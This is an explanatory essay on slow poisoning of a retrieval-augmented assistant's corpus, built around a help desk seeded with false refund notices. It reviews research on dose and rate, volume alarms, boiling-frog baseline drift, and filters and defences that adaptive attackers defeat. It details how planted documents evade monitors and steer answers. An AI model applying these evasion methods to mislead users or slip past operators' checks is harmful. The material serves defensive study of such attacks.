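In the experiments, the attacker knows each question beforehand and fits the false text to it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and confirmed that at least 8 used false texts matched to the exact wording of the target question. Most of the 21 used around 100 target questions per dataset. Xu and colleagues found that only 1 of 15 evaluations centred on questions the attacker did not know in advance, although 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey aim at unknown questions or unknown records.

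PoisonedRAG's results suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing the exact wording of a target question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, the success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 on MS MARCO. They also tried texts that stated the false answer but included nothing extra to help the search find them. These succeeded 69 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 100 on HotpotQA and 57 on MS MARCO. Somebody who just writes plausible false refund notices is closer to this last case, and would succeed less often than the headline figure, but still often.

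Other differences favour the attacker. Benchmark questions ask about public facts, which the model may know from training, whereas it would not know a company's private returns policy. A company's corpus may also contain little on a subject, and Dahal and Xiong's data show that a lack of supporting passages can help the attacker. With one false text per question on HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B's replies contained the attacker's answer in 10 of the 21 cases where all the supporting genuine passages were still among the five passages, and in 19 of the 22 cases where none were. The gap is wide, although the groups are small and the counts rely on string matching.

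At the help desk, tickets expire after three months, so the corpus holds about 450 genuine documents on refunds at any time. Suppose each document fills one passage and the attacker has planted all 42 false ones. If the search drew five passages at random from everything about refunds, at least one would be false for about 36 per cent of questions. But most genuine tickets on refunds will be about late payments and lost parcels, while every false one states a deadline. If only 20 genuine passages give the deadline, the false ones outnumber them two to one, and a random draw of five from those 62 would give the model three or four false passages. Raising *k* to 50 wouldn't help much, because there are only 20 genuine passages on the deadline.

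## What changes when false documents arrive over weeks

The 42 false refund notices outnumber the help desk's genuine passages about the deadline only because the attacker spent weeks adding them. Zou and colleagues found that one to five false texts were often enough to change an answer, so it isn't obvious why an attacker would take that long.

### Dose, rate and dwell time

The *dose* of a poisoning attack is the number of false documents the attacker adds, here 42. The *rate* is how many arrive each day, here one. The *dwell time* is how long a false document stays retrievable. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* measures it from when the search can first return the document until it no longer can. The text may remain in storage well after that.

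The number of false documents in the corpus at any time depends on how fast they arrive and how long each one stays. Help desk tickets expire after about 90 days, so if an attacker added one false ticket a day, the number in place would level off at about 90. Shortening the expiry to 30 days would reduce that to about 30, but genuine tickets would expire just as fast, so one in six of the refund tickets would still be false. A shorter expiry lowers the false share only if the documents that state the official rule are exempt from it.

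The attack starts to work long before all the false documents have arrived. Suppose again that 20 genuine passages state the deadline, and that the search picks five at random from all the passages, genuine or false, that state a deadline.

| Day | False passages so far | Chance that at least one of the five is false | Average number of false passages among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 0.2 |
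| 7 | 7 | 81% | 1.3 |
| 14 | 14 | 94% | 2.1 |
| 28 | 28 | 99% | 2.9 |
| 42 | 42 | over 99% | 3.4 |

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, one false passage among five produced the attacker's answer about half the time, and three false passages produced it about 80% of the time. If the help desk's model behaved similarly, some customers would be told "14 days" within the first week, and the later documents would mainly make that answer more common.

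### Why an attacker might go slowly

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one obscure question probably has no reason to spread the attack over weeks, because one document may be enough.

An attacker who wants to change many answers needs more false texts. Zou and colleagues used 500 for each set of 100 questions. Even a single false claim may need several texts if the attacker cannot predict how customers will ask about it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tested this on a corpus of 600 newsgroup posts by fitting six false texts to one set of questions, then trying other questions on the same topic. False texts reached the top five results for 75 to 88 per cent of the questions they were fitted to, but for only 12 to 38 per cent of the others. They reached none of 40 questions on unrelated topics. The test covered only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed.

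*ToxicRAG* notes that inserting a false claim several times also raises the chance that the search returns it, but uses up more of what the attacker can write to the corpus.

Several documents may also seem to corroborate one another. There is little sign that this matters much to the model, since Dahal and Xiong found that additional false texts worked mainly by crowding out genuine passages. It could matter more to an employee looking into a complaint, who might take five tickets from five senders as independent reports if they were dated weeks apart, but suspect one person if they all arrived in the same minute. This is a plausible guess rather than a measured effect.

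Expiry gives an attacker another reason to keep adding documents. Planted content persists across queries and sessions, as Xu and colleagues point out, but at the help desk it lasts only about three months. An attacker who wants the answer to stay wrong for a year has to keep replacing expired tickets.

Adding the documents at a low, steady rate avoids setting off an alarm based on how many arrive. None of the reasons above requires that rate.

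### What a volume alarm can detect

The help desk receives an average of 5 genuine documents about refunds a day. If they arrive independently, the daily count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 2.2 documents here.

If the attacker added all 42 false documents in one day, the expected count for that day would be 47, almost 19 standard deviations above normal. If the attacker added only one, the expected count would be 6. The help desk receives 6 or more documents on 38 per cent of ordinary days, so an alarm set at that level would go off too often to be useful.

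The extra documents become easier to detect when the operator counts over a longer period. If genuine documents arrive at λ a day and false ones at *r* a day for *T* days, the expected excess in standard deviations is

*z* = *rT* / √(λ*T*) = *r* × √(*T*/λ)

The excess from the attack grows in proportion to time, but the random variation grows only with the square root of time. Over six weeks the operator would expect 210 documents, with a standard deviation of 14.5. The attack raises the expected count to 252, which is 2.9 standard deviations higher. Without an attack, a count of 252 or more would occur in roughly one six-week period in 400.

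That makes detection possible but far from certain:

- An alarm set at three standard deviations would detect this attack a little less than half the time, because the number of genuine documents may also happen to be low.
- Refund requests come in waves, for example after holidays. If the variance is twice what the Poisson distribution implies, the excess falls to 2.0 standard deviations.
- An operator who watches 200 subjects this way should expect a false alarm at the 2.9 level about once every twelve weeks.

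The operator also has to count refund documents separately. The help desk takes in 84,000 documents in six weeks, and adding 42 raises that total by only about 0.14 standard deviations. Even if all 42 came in one day, the day's total would rise by less than one standard deviation. If the alarm tracked only total volume, an attacker would gain nothing by going slowly.

After seven days, most refund questions would retrieve at least one false passage, but the expected excess would be only 1.2 standard deviations. *Cumulative-sum detection*, which adds up small excesses over time, can make better use of the daily counts, but the evidence still takes time to build up.

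### More documents, more chances of discovery

A larger dose also gives the operator more chances to find something. If a filter or a reader has a 5 per cent chance of catching each false document, independently of the others, the chance that all 42 escape is

0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12

A single document would escape detection 95 per cent of the time, and five would all escape 77 per cent of the time. If an attacker adds 42, the odds are better than even that someone will have caught at least one by the fourteenth document, so slow poisoning looks like a bad plan on these assumptions.

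The weak point is the assumption that each document has an independent chance of being caught. All 42 documents make the same false claim, and the attacker may have written them similarly. If the filter has no access to the correct deadline of 30 days, it will pass the forty-second notice for the same reason it passed the first. The table compares three situations in which the average chance of catching a document is 5 per cent.

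| How the checks behave | One document escapes | All 42 escape |
|---|---|---|
| They have an independent 5% chance of catching each document | 95% | 12% |
| There is a 10% chance that they can recognise this kind of falsehood, and if so they catch half | 95% | 90% |
| There is a 5% chance that they can recognise it, and if so they catch every one | 95% | 95% |

If the detection rate *p* depends on the kind of falsehood, the chance that all *n* documents escape detection is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the possible kinds. This is never lower than (1 − average *p*)ⁿ, so a 12 per cent chance of escape is the operator's best case.

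*Bounded Provisional Visibility* shows that detection can depend heavily on the type of document. Its detector caught 125 of 128 false documents of the type the researchers had tuned it for, but only 4 of 64 of another type. At the pooled rate of 67 per cent, it would be practically impossible for 42 false documents to all escape detection. At the second type's rate of about 6 per cent, all 42 would escape about 7 per cent of the time if the detector judged each one independently, and more often if they were close copies.

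The operator can also catch a false document without discovering the attack. The same detector wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean documents. At that rate, the help desk would refuse about 400 genuine documents a day, and one false refund notice among them would attract no attention. The operator discovers the attack only if somebody examines the refused notice, recognises the claim as false and searches for others like it.

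Customers provide a more independent check, because their chance of noticing a wrong answer doesn't depend on the filter's blind spot. A customer who has read the company's returns page may complain when the assistant tells her she has 14 days to return an item. The longer the false documents stay retrievable, the more customers will see the wrong answer, but those who believe it have no reason to complain.

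### Baselines that learn from recent data

The volume calculation assumed that the operator knows the normal rate is 5 a day. But a monitoring system usually has to estimate that rate from recent data, because a fixed figure goes out of date as the business changes. The estimate then includes the false documents.

Suppose the system receives an average of five documents a day, an attacker adds one more each day, and the system compares each day's count with the average of the previous 30 days. On the first day of the attack, the expected count is one above that average. After 15 days the average has risen to 5.5, so the gap is half a document, and after 30 days the average is 6 and the gap is gone. Over six weeks the daily gaps add up to about 16 documents, although the attacker has added 42.

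Intrusion detection researchers call this *boiling frog* poisoning, after the tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on traffic data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal components analysis to find the four patterns that accounted for most of the variation in normal traffic, and raised an alarm when too much of the new traffic didn't fit them.

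The attacker in the experiment wanted to flood one route through the network without setting off the alarm. While the detector was learning, the attacker sent extra, irregular traffic along that route so that large swings there would look normal. The detector missed 4 per cent of floods when trained on clean data, and 24 per cent when the extra traffic raised the average volume on the poisoned links by 10 per cent over one week. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection was 50 per cent.

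A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that attackers can inject much less traffic if they accept a moderately longer attack. Having the detector learn more patterns did not help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for this type of detector.

### How far an attacker can move a baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) worked out the limits for a simpler detector, which calculates the centre of its *n* stored data points and rejects anything more than a radius *r* from that centre. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant point adds points just inside the boundary. Each one pulls the centre a little towards the target, and the boundary moves with it.

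An accepted point lies at most *r* from the centre, so adding it to a collection of *n* points moves the centre by at most about *r*/*n*. If the detector keeps all past data, *n* keeps growing and each new point matters less. After *i* attack points, the displacement *D*, measured in radii, is at most

*D* = ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

If the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, the steps don't shrink, and

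*D* = *i*/*n*

If the detector starts with 1,000 points, an attacker needs about 19,000 more to move its centre by three radii in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. Never discarding old points therefore makes the centre much harder to move, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to genuine change.

These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. When genuine points keep arriving, they pull the centre back, and they pull harder the farther it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the two forces balance at

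*D* = ν / (1 − ν)

However long the attack lasts, there is a limit to how far the centre moves on average. When the attacker's share is 5 per cent, that limit is about 0.05 radii. Prolonging the attack therefore isn't enough to defeat this detector if the attacker's share is small enough.

Kloft and Laskov checked the limit using recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply about 5 to 15 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. In simulations of an attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 per cent, the attacker succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14 per cent. They also proposed that the detector stop learning when its false alarm rate rises, because a centre that has moved far enough starts to exclude genuine data.

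The help desk's attacker supplies 0.05 per cent of all new documents but about 17 per cent of those on refunds. A baseline calculated from the whole intake would hardly move, but it would also be too coarse to reveal anything about refund deadlines. A baseline for refunds alone could reveal a change, and it is also the one that the attacker has a large enough share to shift. (The percentages for web traffic don't carry over directly to documents, but the tradeoff does.)

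Rubinstein's attacker had to prepare the detector because a flood of traffic looks nothing like normal use. A false refund notice already looks like a genuine one, so it may pass without preparation. Gradual change matters more if the help desk compares new notices with those already in the corpus. The first "14 days" notice would contradict all 20 genuine passages. If the system stored the false notices anyway and treated the most common deadline as correct, the genuine notices would look wrong once it had stored 21 false ones.

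### Later experiments disagree about gradual change

Some detectors that learn from recent data can withstand gradual poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied a neural network that monitors industrial equipment and periodically retrains on new readings. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain, and could gradually add false sensor readings. The poisoning worked for a small range of attacks, but it failed for all ten relevant attacks on SWaT, a widely used dataset.

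False values are probably easier to detect in a water plant's sensor data than in a help desk's documents. Physical laws link the readings of pumps, valves and tanks, so a false value for one sensor tends to conflict with the others. The number in a refund notice has no similar link to the rest of the text.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a gradually growing error to the sensor readings of simulated robots. The detectors hardly ever reacted when the error grew slowly and nearly always reacted when it grew faster than a certain rate, with a narrow range between. More sensitive settings lowered that rate, but a larger prediction model made almost no difference. One robot often fell over before any detector had collected enough data to react. Volume alarms at the help desk have a similar problem, because the assistant can give wrong answers before the count becomes unusual.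 However, these results come from a preprint about robots, so they don't provide a threshold for documents.

An attack can also begin before the baseline exists. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) observes that studies of detectors that keep learning don't fully cover contamination of the initial training data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that when a detector stores old examples and consults them at every update, one corrupted example can affect all later updates. An operator who starts monitoring refund notices in the fifth week of the attack would record 6 a day as normal from the beginning.

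### Most RAG experiments add all the poison at once

The boiling-frog results do not measure slow poisoning in RAG. Experiments on RAG mostly insert all the false texts at once and then ask the questions. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* criticises earlier work on defences for mostly using corpora that are static or built in batches. It allows for an attacker who supplies 0.1 to 5 per cent of incoming documents, either steadily or in bursts. But its experiments add six false items partway through and follow them for seconds, because they test how quickly a system can hide unchecked content.

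An ordinary search ranks passages by similarity and ignores when they arrived, so it should return the same results whether the same passages were added in a day or over six weeks. The attack success rates from single-batch experiments with one to five false texts therefore apply to a slow attack too, provided that the documents are still there when a customer asks. A system that favours recent documents would be an exception, because it would give the latest false notices an advantage over older genuine ones.

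A single batch cannot show how many of the 42 documents would get through, how long they would stay, or whether anybody would notice a pattern before the attack was complete. Answering those questions would take an experiment with a realistic stream of new documents, working expiry rules and people who respond to alarms.

### Evidence from the open web

The best-known attempt to influence language models by publishing false content was fast and large. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, summarises investigators' reports on the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, nearly 10,000 a day, apparently more to get them into training data than to reach human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez then audited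 ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

The audit concerned false narratives that the investigators already associated with the network, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of answers to ordinary questions contain propaganda. The audit also doesn't establish how the claims reached the chatbots. A model may have learned them in training, found them through a web search, or picked them up from another outlet that repeated them.

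If reliable outlets haven't written about an obscure claim, a search may return the network's pages because there is little else to find. If that explains the audit's results, a few pages might have worked nearly as well as thousands, which would fit the experiments in which few other passages competed with a single false one. The audit can't show whether the number of articles mattered, because it didn't compare the same claims with and without the network's articles.

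Wikipedia provides some evidence about dwell time. Carlini and colleagues report that about a tenth of the edits that are eventually reverted last longer than a day, even though many volunteers look for vandalism. This figure excludes edits that nobody has reverted, so it doesn't measure how long a convincing hoax survives. A false support ticket would probably last longer than most vandalism, because hardly anyone reads old tickets.

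There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker gradually poisoning a company's RAG corpus. The closest reports concern *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants false information in what an AI assistant remembers between conversations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the technique is mostly confined to research demonstrations and that attackers don't yet use it widely. Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight expects attackers to spread the false information over many interactions to avoid detection. Kasabji also warns that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

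## Why filters that read one document at a time miss subtle falsehoods

Whether all 42 false refund notices reach the corpus depends largely on whether the help desk's filter can detect this kind of falsehood. Most checks on incoming text are *per-document filters*, which accept or reject a document based on that document alone. They are popular because they are fast and need no knowledge of the company's business, but without that knowledge they are bad at detecting a wrong number.

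### From the text to the verdict

The argument against them is short:

1. A per-document filter calculates its verdict from the document's text and nothing else.
2. A true notice and a false one can be identical except for one number.
3. The features that such filters measure, such as style, topic and format, are then the same or nearly the same in both.
4. The filter therefore gives both notices the same verdict, unless the true one was already close to the limit.

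A filter that examines only the text can't tell from the number that "14 days" is false and 30 is correct. Another company may really give its customers 14 days, and its genuine notice could match the false one word for word. The filter must return the same verdict on both, so it either rejects the true notice or passes the false one. Better engineering doesn't help, because whether a notice is true depends on the company's policy, which is not in the document.

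This also limits the detection rate. If false notices have the same distribution of scores as genuine ones, any threshold rejects the same share of each, so a filter that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine notices would catch 1 per cent of the false ones. If the chance of catching each false notice were independent of the others, all 42 false notices would pass about 66 per cent of the time.

Filters that read one document at a time can still catch some false documents. A language model that learned the capital of France in training can reject a document that gets it wrong. Careless attackers also leave traces, such as odd phrasing or a repeated template, that distinguish their documents from genuine ones. Much of the detection reported in experiments relies on these traces, which an attacker can remove without correcting the falsehood.

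### Scans for code, personal data and instructions

A malware scanner searches a file for harmful code, and a personal-data scanner searches for things like card numbers and home addresses. Neither checks whether the text is correct, so changing 30 to 14 doesn't affect the result of either scan. Operators still need both scans for other reasons. The personal-data scan may stop more genuine tickets than false ones, since real customers tend to include their names and addresses.

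Injection classifiers are trained to recognise instructions aimed at an AI system, and the false refund notice contains none. A vendor's detection rate for planted instructions therefore doesn't measure how well its classifier detects false statements.

### Perplexity and exact duplicates

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ) )

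where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token *x*ᵢ after processing the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Garbled text scores high, so a filter that rejects high perplexity can catch attacks that fill a document with unnatural strings of words.

Zou and colleagues tested whether perplexity could separate their false texts from genuine ones and found that it could not. Researchers usually summarize such a test by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, give the results as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. The false texts were usually more predictable than the genuine ones, presumably because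 a language model had written them.

An operator could reverse the rule and reject the most predictable text, which would change those figures to 0.75 and 0.88. But the reversed rule would filter out smooth prose, so at the help desk it might hold back the carefully edited official returns page and let through a customer's misspelt ticket.

The exact perplexity scores call for some caution because it is unclear how Zou and colleagues obtained them. They name cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model they used, but it is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens without assigning them probabilities.

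They also tested exact-duplicate removal, which compares cryptographic hashes and deletes any text identical to another. This check uses more than one document, but it can detect only texts that match character for character. The attack's success rate stayed at 97, 99 and 91 per cent on the three question sets, because the language model had worded each false text differently. When Mohanty and colleagues applied perplexity and duplicate filtering together to the same texts, the success rate fell by two points on Natural Questions and by four on HotpotQA.

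### A $50,000 change that hardly moves an embedding

An outlier filter embeds each new document and rejects it if the embedding lies too far from the rest of the corpus, which catches documents on unusual subjects. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) measured how this kind of filter handles a document with an incorrect figure.

Patil took 12 passages in the style of US government guidance, changed their figures to make 174 pairs of original and altered text, and embedded both versions with two widely used models, MiniLM and BGE. When Patil raised a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings was 0.9998, an angle of about one degree.

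The size of the change made no visible difference. These are the averages for MiniLM:

| Change in the number | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 54 | 0.9989 |
| 1–5% | 31 | 0.9983 |
| 5–10% | 15 | 0.9990 |
| 10–50% | 34 | 0.9990 |
| 50–100% | 14 | 0.9993 |
| Over 100% | 26 | 0.9989 |

Patil then counted how many of the 174 pairs a filter would flag at different thresholds, where the threshold is how far the similarity can fall below 1. With either model, the filter flagged none at 0.05 or 0.08. At 0.02, it flagged one pair with MiniLM and three with BGE. Another 100 pairs, made from real publications of the IRS, the US tax authority, had an average similarity of 0.9996, and the filter flagged none of them at 0.05.

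An actual outlier filter would do no better, because it doesn't have the original to compare with. It measures how far each document's embedding is from the centre of the corpus, and altering a document can change that distance by no more than the embedding moves. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.9998 between the original and the altered version means the embedding moved by 0.02. If the genuine passage was 0.80 from the centre, the false one is between 0.78 and 0.82, and a filter that rejected it would also reject many genuine passages.

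Patil also offers a proof that embedding filters must fail in this way. Many embedding models produce a vector for each token and then average them. For a passage of *n* tokens with vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the embedding is

η = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*ᵢ

If the changed number takes up *t* tokens, and none of their vectors moves by more than *B*, then the embedding moves by at most

(*t*/*n*) × *B*

That is *B*/300 for one changed token in a 300-token passage. *B* does not depend on the size of the change in dollars, because the model processes "15" and "65" as two vocabulary items and does not subtract one from the other.

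The proof assumes that only the number's own vectors change. But most current embedding models are *transformers*, neural networks that calculate each token's vector from the tokens around it. Replacing 30 with 14 can therefore change the vectors for "days", "refund" and every other word in the passage. If all *n* vectors can move by up to *B*, the bound on the embedding is *B*, however long the passage is, and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

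The theorem also has two smaller problems. Even if the other vectors did stay fixed, with *B* at 2 and a threshold of 0.05, the bound would guarantee a miss only in passages of more than 40 tokens, and many support tickets are shorter. The theorem also uses the straight-line distance between embeddings, whereas the measurements use 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a threshold of 0.05 means different things in the two parts of the paper.

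The conclusion may well still be right, but its support has to come from the measurements, which cover two embedding models and a narrow range of official prose. In a later test by Patil, an embedding filter caught 79 of 430 alterations to real IRS text, or 18 per cent. It caught almost the same share of one-dollar changes as of changes between $100 and $1,000, which suggests that it was reacting to something about the passages rather than to the alterations. Running the filter on the unaltered passages would settle this, but Patil reports a false alarm rate only for RAGShield itself, which compares numbers with a registry of claims instead of using embeddings.

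In a smaller test, an embedding filter caught 79 per cent of the alterations that substituted an earlier year's figures. Patil attributes this to the year in the text, which also changed and shifted the embedding further than a dollar amount did.

### A language model as judge

A language model can assess what a document means, so an operator might use one to check whether each new document looks false. How well this works should depend on what the model learned in training. One of Zou and colleagues' false answers puts the wreck of the Titanic in the Pacific, which a capable model would surely flag. Another gives the area of a basketball court as 5,000 square feet instead of 4,700, which is easier to miss. An error in the help desk's return period is even harder to catch, because the correct period probably wasn't in the model's training data and 14 days is an ordinary answer.

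A judge could still catch a notice that contradicts itself or gives customers an implausible period such as 14 years. It could also flag suspicious writing, but it would again be detecting traces of tampering rather than the falsehood itself.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models judge documents one at a time. Mohanty and colleagues report that CorruptRAG, a single-document attack by Zhang and colleagues, remained largely effective when a language model was used to detect it. The test questions were about public facts, so the model's training could help it spot false claims.

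### TriShieldRAG before and after the attacker adapted

If each filter misses something, it is tempting to combine several. Mohanty and colleagues built a defence with three layers:

- The first screens each document as it arrives. It scores the repetition of words, certain telltale patterns and the distance from the centre of the corpus, and rejects a document whose combined score reaches 0.5.
- The second gives each retrieved passage a trust score, based 45 per cent on its source, 35 per cent on how many words it shares with the other retrieved passages, and 20 per cent on its relevance to the question.
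- The third asks Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 to answer from the remaining passages and accepts an answer if at least two agree. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the passages and tries once more.

They tested the defence by adding Zou and colleagues' false texts, five for each of 100 questions, to the full corpora for Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They then repeated the test with an attacker who had adapted to the defence. This attacker had no access to the retriever, changed only superficial features of the documents, and left the false passages unchanged. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded.

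| Question set | Defence | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79 | 56 |
| Natural Questions | TriShieldRAG | 1 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | None | 89 | 86 |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10 | 85 |

On Natural Questions, the defence cut the original attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent. The adapted attack succeeded more often with the defence (62 per cent) than without it (56 per cent).

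Nearly all of the original improvement came from the first layer, and almost entirely from a single indicator within it. The original false documents each scored exactly 0.500, the lowest score that the filter rejects, because of a shared surface feature. The distance check contributed nothing because the program never calculated the centre of the corpus. Once the attacker removed the shared feature, all 500 documents passed.

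The comparison with 56 per cent slightly understates the defence's benefit, however. An attacker facing an undefended system has no reason to adapt and would use the original documents, which succeed 79 per cent of the time. Adapting to the defence lowers the attacker's success rate, so the better comparison is probably 79 with 62 per cent on Natural Questions and 89 with 85 per cent on HotpotQA. Those reductions are still small for a defence that can need six model calls per question.

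The second and third layers compare passages or answers instead of filtering each document separately, but they failed as well. False texts about the same question repeat the same claim in similar words, so they seem consistent with one another. Mohanty and colleagues expected the word-overlap score to start favouring false texts once they made up half of the retrieved passages. It did so at 21 per cent on Natural Questions, 25 per cent on HotpotQA and 56 per cent on MS MARCO.

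The second layer had an advantage that no real system would have, because every false document in the experiments carried a source label identifying it as poisoned. This label lowered the document's trust score by 0.18 compared with an unlabelled document.

Agreement among the three models was no safeguard either. In a controlled test with the first layer bypassed, the attack succeeded on 13 per cent of the questions when one of the five passages was false and on 99 per cent when all five were. The models agreed most when all five passages were false, because they were all answering from the same false evidence.

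Mohanty and colleagues attribute the extra six points to the third layer, which they think discarded genuine passages as the least trusted. Their own counts don't fit this explanation very well, because in the controlled test that layer never discarded a genuine passage when three or more of the five passages were false. The choice of models may explain part of the gap. The undefended system used one model, while the defended one took a vote among several, and the researchers saw the two smaller models outvote Claude when Claude had the right answer.

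Mohanty and colleagues also point to a precedent in earlier work on attacks against machine learning, where ten proposed detection methods all failed once somebody designed attacks specifically against them. A help-desk attacker may not know how the filter works, but one who adds documents over six weeks has time to find out which kinds get through.

### A falsehood divided among several documents

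Each false notice so far has stated the wrong deadline outright, so a reader who knew the policy could reject it on sight. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) studies an attack that spreads one false claim across five documents, each plausible when read alone.

They tested it in 108 configurations, which combined two question sets, three kinds of retriever, three settings for the number of retrieved passages, three arrangements of databases and two language models. A regression then estimated how much each choice changed the attack's success rate when the others stayed the same:

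| Change | Effect on attack success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Poisoning two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Searching a graph of linked documents instead of matching keywords | −6.4 |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 |

Retrieving more passages helps this attack because its false documents work together, and a search that returns only two passages may miss most of them. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that retrieving far more passages than there were false texts weakened their attack. The two results are compatible because this attack used five false documents per question and the search never returned more than five passages.

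The two database effects, 11.0 and −8.4 points, both apply to a system with two poisoned databases, so it comes out only 2.6 points worse than a system with one. The second database was a copy of the first, so the experiment can't show whether more varied sources would help. The regression gives differences between configurations, not how often the attack succeeded overall.

Pereira and colleagues also scored how visible the poisoning was within each document. Their scoring program classified most of the text in the divided attack as normal, but much less of the text in an ordinary poisoning attack. The program was given both the false claim and the correct answer, an advantage a real filter would not have.

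But the score gives a sentence 45 points out of 100 for stating the false claim, so an attack that states the claim less often will score lower almost by definition. The result would be more convincing if the documents got past a filter that somebody else had built.

### True documents that present only one side

Some harmful documents contain no false statements. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, define *stance poisoning* as adding factually correct but one-sided documents so that a system's answers favor the attacker's position. For example, an attacker might collect real complaints about a courier and leave out every satisfied customer. Even a filter with access to every fact about the courier would have to pass each complaint, because the distortion comes from how the documents were selected.

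The researchers took 210 controversial questions and added documents that shifted the evidence first towards one side and then towards the other. A separate model rated each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it, and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the ratings across all questions. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9 per cent of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four language models moved in the attacker's direction. The more documents they added, the further the answers moved.

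Their defence works on the retrieved passages as a group. It selects two that support the proposition, two that oppose it and one that is neutral, and adds an instruction to avoid bias. Across eight settings, the average rating moved 0.11 to 0.35 closer to 0. The improvement was statistically clear in six settings, but not in the two with the fewest added documents.

A balanced selection makes sense for a question that has no settled answer. Using one for the refund deadline would be a mistake, because it might present 30 days and 14 days as two respectable opinions. An operator therefore has to decide which questions are matters of opinion before using such a defence.

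### One false document among 2,000

Suppose that somebody nevertheless built a filter that caught 95 per cent of false documents and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of genuine ones. The help desk takes in about 2,000 documents a day, and one of them is false. On an average day the filter would flag 0.95 false documents and 1 per cent of the 1,999 genuine ones, or about 20. The share of its alarms that are correct is

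0.95 / (0.95 + 19.99) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag no more than about one genuine document in 2,100.

An employee could read each day's twenty-one alarms in about an hour, but will probably start skimming after the first few hundred harmless ones. The false notice also looks like the others unless the employee knows the returns policy or looks it up. If the filter instead deleted whatever it flagged, the company would lose about 840 genuine documents over the six weeks.

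About two of the 42 false notices would still get through. If the corpus again has 20 genuine passages about the deadline, and the search picks five at random from all the passages that state a deadline, true or false, at least one of the two false notices would reach the model for about 41 per cent of questions about the deadline.

If the operator applied the same filter only to documents about refunds, it would raise about one alarm a day and be right 95 per cent of the time, because one of the six such documents that arrive on an average day is false. Restricting the filter to certain subjects helps the operator more than any likely improvement in the filter would, but the operator must know beforehand which subjects an attacker would choose.

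### What changes when the judge has a reference

A language model should do much better if it receives the official returns policy along with each new notice. It could compare 14 with 30 and flag the difference, even if it had never encountered the company before. (Comparing numbers isn't foolproof either. Patil puts the error rate of language models on simple comparisons at 10 to 30 per cent, but cites no source for this.)

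A judge that checks each notice against the company's policy can distinguish a false notice from an identical one that is true at another company, but it is no longer a per-document filter. For every subject that matters, the operator needs a correct, up-to-date reference that the attacker cannot alter, and a way to match each new document to the right reference. No such reference will exist for much of what customers write in tickets.

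Searching the corpus for passages on the same subject would be a simpler way to get a reference, but it is reliable only while genuine passages about the deadline outnumber false ones. In this attack, they do so for less than three weeks.

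## Comparing claims across documents and over time

Checking one notice against the official returns policy is easy, but checking 2,000 documents a day on every subject that matters is hard. Software can do much of this work if it first reduces documents to claims, which are short records that a program can compare. It can then compare documents that are in the corpus at the same time, or follow one claim from day to day. As false documents accumulate, the first method gets harder and the second gets easier.

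### From sentences to a registry

RAGShield, Patil's system for government documents, reduces each figure to an entity, an attribute, a value and a unit. A sentence giving the standard tax deduction for single filers becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, US dollars). The help desk's rule would become (returns period, all customers, 30, days).

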